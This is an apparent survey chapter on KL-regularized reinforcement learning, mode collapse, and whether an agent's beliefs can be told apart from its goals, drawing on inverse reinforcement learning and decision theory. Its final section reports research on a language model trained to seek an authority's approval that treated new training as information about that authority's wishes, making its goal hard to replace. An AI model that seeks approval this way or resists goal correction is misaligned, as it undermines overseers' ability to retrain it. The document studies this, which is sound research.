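### Does the penalty lead to a few repeated answers?

Reinforcement learning often improves a model's chance of solving a problem at the first attempt but lowers its chance of solving it at least once in many attempts, according to *The Choice of Divergence* (2026). This is a sign of the loss of variety that reward matching is meant to prevent. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective itself is to blame, and that even perfect training would often produce a model with little variety. Their argument starts from the ratio of two answers' probabilities at the optimum:

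ln [π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β'

Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and their rewards differ by 0.1. With β' = 0.1, the better answer becomes e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β' = 0.001, a common setting according to GX-Chen and colleagues, it becomes e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Only the ratio of the reward difference to β' matters, so whether a given β' leads to collapse depends on the scale of the rewards.

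If two answers have the same reward, their relative probability in the optimal model is the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β'. For example, if the reference model gives one correct answer 15 times the probability of another, the optimal model does too. If the less likely answer has the higher reward, the two become equally likely at some value of β'. Above that value, the answer with the higher reference probability is more likely, and below it, the answer with the higher reward is. In one simulation, the answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the value was 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13.

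*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. This proof and the argument above are both correct, although they seem to conflict. A nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and an answer that unlikely will never be sampled. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only when β' is large enough compared with the differences in reward.

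For rewards of 1 and 0, Dymetman shows that, as β' approaches zero, the optimum approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model conditioned on being correct. In one example, the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and the filtered model gives them 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The filtered model keeps all the variety that the reference model had among correct answers. For any β' above zero, the optimum also raises the total probability of a correct answer to each problem, so the chance of success in many attempts should rise. If a trained model's chance falls below the reference model's, training must have failed to reach the optimum.

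Dymetman's explanation is that the network can't represent the filtered model exactly, and that a low β' then favours accuracy over variety. Suppose the network can represent only two models in the example. One is correct 93% of the time and divides its correct answers as the filtered model does. The other is correct 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The KL divergence from the reference is 0.44 for the more varied model and 1.22 for the concentrated one. The concentrated model's reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78β' larger, so it scores better whenever β' is below about 0.064.

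Korbak and colleagues' two kinds of failure correspond to the two sides of this debate. GX-Chen and colleagues blame the target, while Dymetman blames the approximation for right-or-wrong rewards. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, also blame the approximation, specifically the order of the distributions in KL(π ‖ π*), which lets a model leave out some of the answers in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the order matters much less if the network is flexible enough to match the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) blames the goal of maximizing expected reward and treats the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's current probability.

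GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the target by giving extra reward to good answers that the reference model rarely produces. They pick one good answer z as an anchor and replace the reward of every other good answer y with

r(z) + β' · ln [π₀(z)/π₀(y)]

All good answers are then equally likely at the optimum. In the paper's experiments, this improved both quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules. The bonus also changes the reward we can recover. If the common and rare answers from the earlier example were both correct, the rare one would get a bonus of 0.1 · ln 4, or about 0.14. Someone who calculated the implicit rewards without knowing about the bonus would wrongly conclude that the designers considered the rare answer better.

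Rewards are also harder to recover from a collapsed model. In theory, the log ratios still contain them, since 0.001 · ln(e¹⁰⁰) = 0.1, the original difference in reward. But a model that learns from its own samples will practically never produce the less likely answer, so training can't correct that answer's probability, and the implicit reward computed from it could be far from the true one.

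## Can beliefs and goals be told apart once they are stored in one distribution?

We can't tell an agent's beliefs from its goals if we have only their product. An agent that conditions on success multiplies each outcome's probability by its optimality likelihood, and many pairs of beliefs and goals give the same product. To separate them, we need to already know one of the two or observe the agent in more than one situation.

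### One product, many pairs

Three agents are about to toss a coin. One thinks the coin is fair and wants heads, another expects heads and doesn't care how it lands, and the third expects heads but wants tails.

| Agent | Belief (heads, tails) | Optimality likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants heads | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Merely expects heads | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.20 |
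| Expects heads, wants tails | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50, 1.00 | 0.40, 0.20 |

After conditioning on success, all three give heads a probability of 2/3. The logarithm of the product is ln b(x) + βu(x), where b is the belief, so we can add any function of x to one term and subtract it from the other without changing the sum. Likelihoods can't exceed 1, which in this example limits the belief in heads to between 0.4 and 0.8. This limit disappears if we know only the normalized distribution.

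The agents still behave differently. Suppose each of them can press a button that makes the coin land heads. Without the button, all three have a 0.6 chance of success. Pressing it raises that chance to 0.8 for the agent that wants heads, lowers it to 0.5 for the one that wants tails, and leaves it unchanged for the indifferent one. Someone who knew only the shared distribution couldn't predict which of them would press it.

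### Where each framework keeps the goal

Control as inference represents beliefs in the world model and the goal in the optimality variable. The two mix only when the agent conditions on O = 1, which also changes the transition probabilities, as it did for the robot at the drawbridge. A programmer who keeps the original world model and optimality variable can always return to them.

Millidge and colleagues argue that active inference loses a degree of freedom by building the goal into the model of the world. They illustrate this with a variant that encodes the goal as a biased probability of each observation in each state, p̃(o | s). If this equals the optimality likelihood and the agent sees the state directly, the variant has the same objective as control as inference. When the state is hidden, control as inference has one likelihood for what the agent will observe and another for what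 counts as optimal, while the variant has to use a single likelihood for both. If the delivery robot stores the desirability of each junction instead of the reliability of the road signs, it can no longer use the signs to find out where it is.

Mixing goals into beliefs about states can also distort perception. Suppose the robot is equally likely to be on the customer's street or the next one, and street signs are right 80% of the time. After seeing a sign for the next street, it should give the customer's street a probability of 0.2. But if its model starts with a probability of 0.9 for the customer's street because that is its goal, the probability after seeing the sign is 0.69. An observer who found the 0.9 in the robot's memory couldn't tell whether it came from a good map or from the robot's goal.

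Standard implementations of active inference avoid this by storing p̃ separately. The agents that Torresan and colleagues trained, for example, learned the effects of their actions from experience, while the researchers set the preferences. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which the agent fits its model of transitions and observations by minimizing variational free energy and uses expected free energy only to choose actions. An agent built this way has as many separate parts as one that uses control as inference. The lost degree of freedom is therefore a problem for agents that store only the biased model, not for active inference in general.

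Millidge also changed his explanation of why active inference agents seek information. The 2020 paper attributed this to encoding goals as priors instead of likelihoods. His 2021 thesis attributes it to their use of expected free energy, which he doesn't consider essential to active inference. If the agent uses variational free energy instead, its objective is the same as in control as inference, except that it lacks the penalty for unpredictable observations. The thesis still attributes that difference to how goals are encoded. But expected free energy does contain such a penalty, its ambiguity term.

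In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Millidge calls the difference in encoding "relatively technical" and describes active inference as "essentially isomorphic" to reinforcement learning. That may be fair for someone designing an algorithm, who can choose either encoding, but someone trying to work out an existing agent's goals has to use the encoding the agent already has.

Imohiosen, Watson and Peters also play down the difference in *Active Inference or Control as Inference* (2020). They argue that the optimality variable is just a way to turn any cost function into a log likelihood, and that it is unnecessary when the goal is to reach particular observations. Their agent has a single list of measurements, which are real up to the present and after that are the ones the agent wants. For a thermostat, the list might be 18.1, 18.3, 20, 20. The variance attached to each entry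 represents sensor noise for the real measurements and the agent's tolerance for missing its target for the desired ones. In their demonstration, the agent estimates its state for 50 steps, then switches to control and finds the same solution as a standard method of optimal control.

This agent distinguishes evidence from goals by recording when its entries switch from one to the other. Without that record, an entry of 20 degrees with a variance of 1 could be a reading from a slightly noisy thermometer or a mild preference for 20 degrees.

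There is also an argument for not separating beliefs and goals. Millidge's thesis connects active inference with embodied views of the mind, which hold that perception exists to support useful action and doesn't have to be accurate. In a comment on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, Leon Lang describes how an agent might work this way. It first wrongly predicts the world it wants, then changes the world to make the prediction true. Lang was not sure whether to believe this account. Even if such an agent acts well, we would have trouble giving it a new goal, because we wouldn't know which of its predictions to change.

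### Exchanging probability for utility

So far, the agent has stored only one distribution. But even if we know all of an agent's preferences between its options, there may be several ways to divide them into probabilities and utilities. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker discovered this in the 1960s. Rosas and colleagues write the exchange as

p′(x) = g(u(x)) · p(x)/Σ g(u(y)) · p(y)

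u′(x) = u(x)/g(u(x))

where g(u) = 1 + k·u for some number k that keeps g positive for every outcome. Outcomes with high utility become more probable if k is positive, and their utilities shrink to compensate. When we multiply p′ by u′, the factor g cancels everywhere except in the normalizing sum, which equals 1 + k · EU. The new expected utility is therefore

EU′ = EU/(1 + k · EU)

This increases with EU, so every option keeps its place in the ranking. With k = 1, the safe action and the gamble look like this:

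| | Original | Exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of good, middling and bad | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.50, 0 |
| Chance that the gamble gives the good outcome | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Expected utility of the safe action | 1 | 0.50 |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 0.90 | 0.47 |

We can describe the agent either as realistic about the gamble and neutral about risk, or as too optimistic about the gamble but cautious, valuing the middling outcome at 75% of the way from bad to good. Both descriptions predict that it takes the safe action.

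*Probability is real, and value is complex* (Demski, 2018) explains why people call this a rotation and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant. We draw each event as an arrow whose horizontal component is its probability and whose vertical component is its probability times its expected utility, so the arrow's slope is the event's expected utility. Rotating all the arrows by the same angle preserves the order of their slopes, as long as no arrow passes the vertical.

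In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between a left and a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds is real. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the left path is worth −0.5 and the right path 0.5. The left path is worth 0.25 on average and the right path −0.25, so the traveller goes left. After a rotation of 30 degrees, these averages become 0.97 and 0.29, so the traveller still goes left. But the probability of Left World is now 0.25 if the traveller goes left and 0.69 if the traveller goes right, as if the choice of path were evidence about which world is real.

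We can use this oddity to rule out rotations. Suppose the gamble again depends on a wheel that the agent can't influence. In the exchanged description, "win" has a probability of 0.71 if the agent gambles and 0.45 if it doesn't. If we require that the agent's choice can't be evidence about the wheel, only the original description is left. Demski notes that Savage's axioms for expected utility also exclude rotations, but regards this as cheating. Rotations are also impossible if utilities are unbounded both above and below, because 1 + k·u would be negative for some outcome unless k were zero.

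Jeffrey's theory also mixes beliefs with goals because it assigns utilities, which he called desirabilities, to events that could happen in several ways. The desirability of "the gamble gives either the good or the bad outcome" is 0.9, and it rises if the good outcome becomes more likely, even if the agent's tastes haven't changed. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, suggests factoring out the agent's beliefs by looking only at fully specified possibilities. This avoids averaging over the ways an event could happen, but a rotation also changes the utilities of fully specified outcomes, here from 2 and 1 to 0.67 and 0.50.

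Rotations and the cross-entropy identity are different operations, though they are easy to confuse because both turn utilities into probabilities. A rotation changes the agent's predictions by multiplying them by utility. The identity leaves those predictions as they were and adds a second distribution, p̃, which it makes from the utilities alone and which therefore contains only the goal. In another comment on Wentworth's post, Adele Lopez suggested that the identity gives an intuitive explanation of rotations. AlexMennen replied that he didn't see the connection, since only a rotation starts from the agent's beliefs.

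The identity and the rotation also need different functions. The identity uses an exponential, but a rotation with an exponential g wouldn't preserve preferences. For example, an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent between the safe action and a gamble with equal chances of the good and bad outcomes. With g(u) = exp(u), the safe action's new expected utility would be 0.37 and the gamble's would be 0.24, so the maximizer would no longer be indifferent.

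### What a single policy leaves open

The simplest way to separate beliefs from goals is to know one of them. If we know that the coin is fair, we can divide the products 0.40 and 0.20 by 0.5 and recover the likelihoods 0.8 and 0.4. We can do the same for actions if we know the reference policy, which for a fine-tuned language model is the reference model.

We can recover an agent's utility function from the distribution only if the agent's beliefs match what we know. A robot that keeps taking the drawbridge may overestimate the chance that the bridge is down, enjoy risk, or like bridges. An observer who assumes that the robot knows the true odds will attribute any behavior caused by its mistaken beliefs to its goals.

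Even correct beliefs are not enough when the agent plans ahead. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that maximize discounted reward plus an entropy bonus. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ, the temperature and the agent's exact policy. They prove that for any function v of the state, the reward

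r(s, a) = (1/β) · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

makes the observed policy optimal and gives each state the value v(s). The policy contains no information about v. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers, but the policy fixes only n(k − 1) of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n numbers are the values of the states.

Suppose that each minute the robot chooses to spend the next minute at the depot or at the market, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. It chooses the market 71% of the time, wherever it is. A reward of 1 for every minute at the market would produce exactly the same policy as a reward of 0.9 for every decision to go to the market or stay there, and either could explain the robot's choices.

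### Changing the environment

Cao and colleagues show that if two agents have the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities, their policies together can determine the reward up to a constant. The two problems must differ enough that a change in the values of the states can't explain the same pair of policies. The table shows how often the robot at the depot would choose the market under each explanation.

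| Situation | Reward for being at the market | Reward for heading there |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71% | 71% |
| Robot ignores the future (γ = 0) | 50% | 71% |
| Barrier keeps the robot at the depot | 50% | 71% |
| Last minute before the task ends | 50% | 71% |

A robot that values being at the market has no reason to drive at a barrier, but a robot rewarded for heading toward the market does. The difference matters in practice because the two explanations predict the same behavior until somebody puts up a barrier.

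The approach in the last row needs only one robot in one environment. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues, prove that a known deadline can be enough if rewards don't change over time and the agent's actions are sufficiently varied. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay at its starting point and reach every other state within d moves, a task of d + 1 steps is long enough.

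The situations must also differ enough for the two explanations to predict measurably different choices. If we compared robots with discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the log odds of choosing the market would differ by only 0.01 under one explanation and not at all under the other. We would need several hundred thousand observed choices to detect this difference, but only a few dozen if the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.

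*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends these results to any number of agents and to approximately known transition probabilities. It suggests that a single agent that adapted to a changing environment could also provide the data. The paper also proves that rewards can remain unidentifiable when the state includes variables the agent can't influence. For example, if a delivery robot got an extra reward on sunny days but the weather had no effect on its deliveries, its driving would never reveal the extra reward.

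### Rewards that depend on what happens next

Cao and colleagues define rewards over states and actions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) also lets the reward depend on the next state, which makes the reward harder to recover. The agent's policy then depends only on each action's average reward over the possible next states, so moving reward from one next state to another doesn't change the policy as long as that average stays the same.

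An observer who knows β and has set the utility of the middling outcome to 1 can learn from the agent's choices between the safe action and the gamble that the gamble's average utility is 0.9. The observer still can't tell which of the gamble's outcomes the agent prefers, because utilities of 2 for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one give that average, and so do utilities of 0 for the good outcome and 1.64 for the bad one.

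If the chance of the good outcome rose to 0.9, the gamble would be worth 1.8 to an agent that likes the good outcome and 0.16 to one that likes the bad outcome. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities of a new environment differ from those of the old one, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give an action any average value. A reward learned in a simulator may therefore be useless in the real world, even if the two environments differ only slightly.

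Observing the agent at both odds solves the problem in this case, because the equations 0.45g + 0.55b = 0.9 and 0.9g + 0.1b = 1.8 have only one solution, which is g = 2 for the good outcome and b = 0 for the bad one.

We can also avoid the agent's predictions by asking for comparisons between things that have already happened. Skalse and colleagues show that if someone compares pieces of finished trajectories, and the probability of each answer follows a softmax with a known β, the answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Errors help because people make more of them when two options are close in value. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal only how they rank the trajectories. These results assume unlimited data and people who choose by a softmax, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data rarely fits such assumptions exactly.

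### Replacing the goal

If we can open up the agent, there is a more direct test:

1. Record what the agent predicts will happen after each action.
2. Replace the part of the agent that is supposed to contain the goal.
3. Check that its predictions are unchanged, and that it now makes the choices that follow from the old predictions and the new goal.

This test can separate descriptions that agree on all of the agent's original choices. Suppose we give the agent from the rotation example a new goal, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the good, middling and bad outcomes. If the agent believes the gamble has a 0.55 probability of the bad outcome, the gamble is worth 1.10 and the agent should take it. If it believes that probability is 0.29, the gamble is worth 0.58 and the agent should stay with the safe action.

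An agent that stores only the product of its prior and likelihood can't pass the test without outside help. Suppose the products are 0.40 for heads and 0.20 for tails, and we want the agent to prefer tails, with new likelihoods of 0.4 for heads and 0.8 for tails. If the agent believes the coin is fair, the new probability of tails should be 2/3. If we wrongly assume that it expected heads with probability 2/3, we would set the probability of tails to only 1/2.

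An agent's goal can be replaced if it is stored separately from its beliefs, but the old goal may still have shaped what the agent learned. In Torresan and colleagues' experiments, agents with a preferred tile for every time step learned less about the rest of the grid than the other agents did. If we gave one of them a new goal in a corner it had rarely visited, its predictions would stay the same but might not be good enough to get it there.

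Recent experiments have tried parts of the test. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) examines a model that predicts an agent's destination from its movements, with separate channels for the agent's beliefs, desires and path. Halfway through each journey, the researchers edited only the belief channel, changing the agent's supposed belief about its actual destination to "closed" and marking similar places as open.

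The predicted probability of the original destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar agents and 2.4 points for new ones. Both changes are in the right direction but small for an agent that supposedly believes its destination is closed. The test episodes came from only 15 agents, and after the researchers allowed for this, the result for familiar agents was borderline (p = 0.052), while the result for new agents remained significant (p = 0.0006). The experiment shows that a model of other agents can keep their beliefs and desires partly separate, but separating an agent's own beliefs and desires is a different problem.

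In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers changed the goals of trained agents by retraining them. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of coloured object each, then made 96 more by adding a second stage of training with another object. They measured which object the agents chose from pairs they hadn't seen together in training. This tests whether the new preferences are coherent, but not whether retraining also changed the agents' predictions.

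Language models pose a further difficulty, because a change to one belief can spread to others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports an attempt to find out whose approval a model was seeking. The researchers took a model trained to care about what OpenAI's leadership wanted, and trained it further on documents about a fictional EU regulation that favoured a certain style of Python code. The model switched to that style. In its written reasoning, it concluded that the leadership endorsed the regulation, so the switch was not evidence that it had started to care about the EU.

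The researchers saw the same result in every model they tried, whichever authority the documents named. They call this "belief transfer", and it led them to a design that contrasts the wishes of different authorities. It would also make it harder to replace a language model's goal through training, since the model could learn the new goal as information about what somebody else wants.
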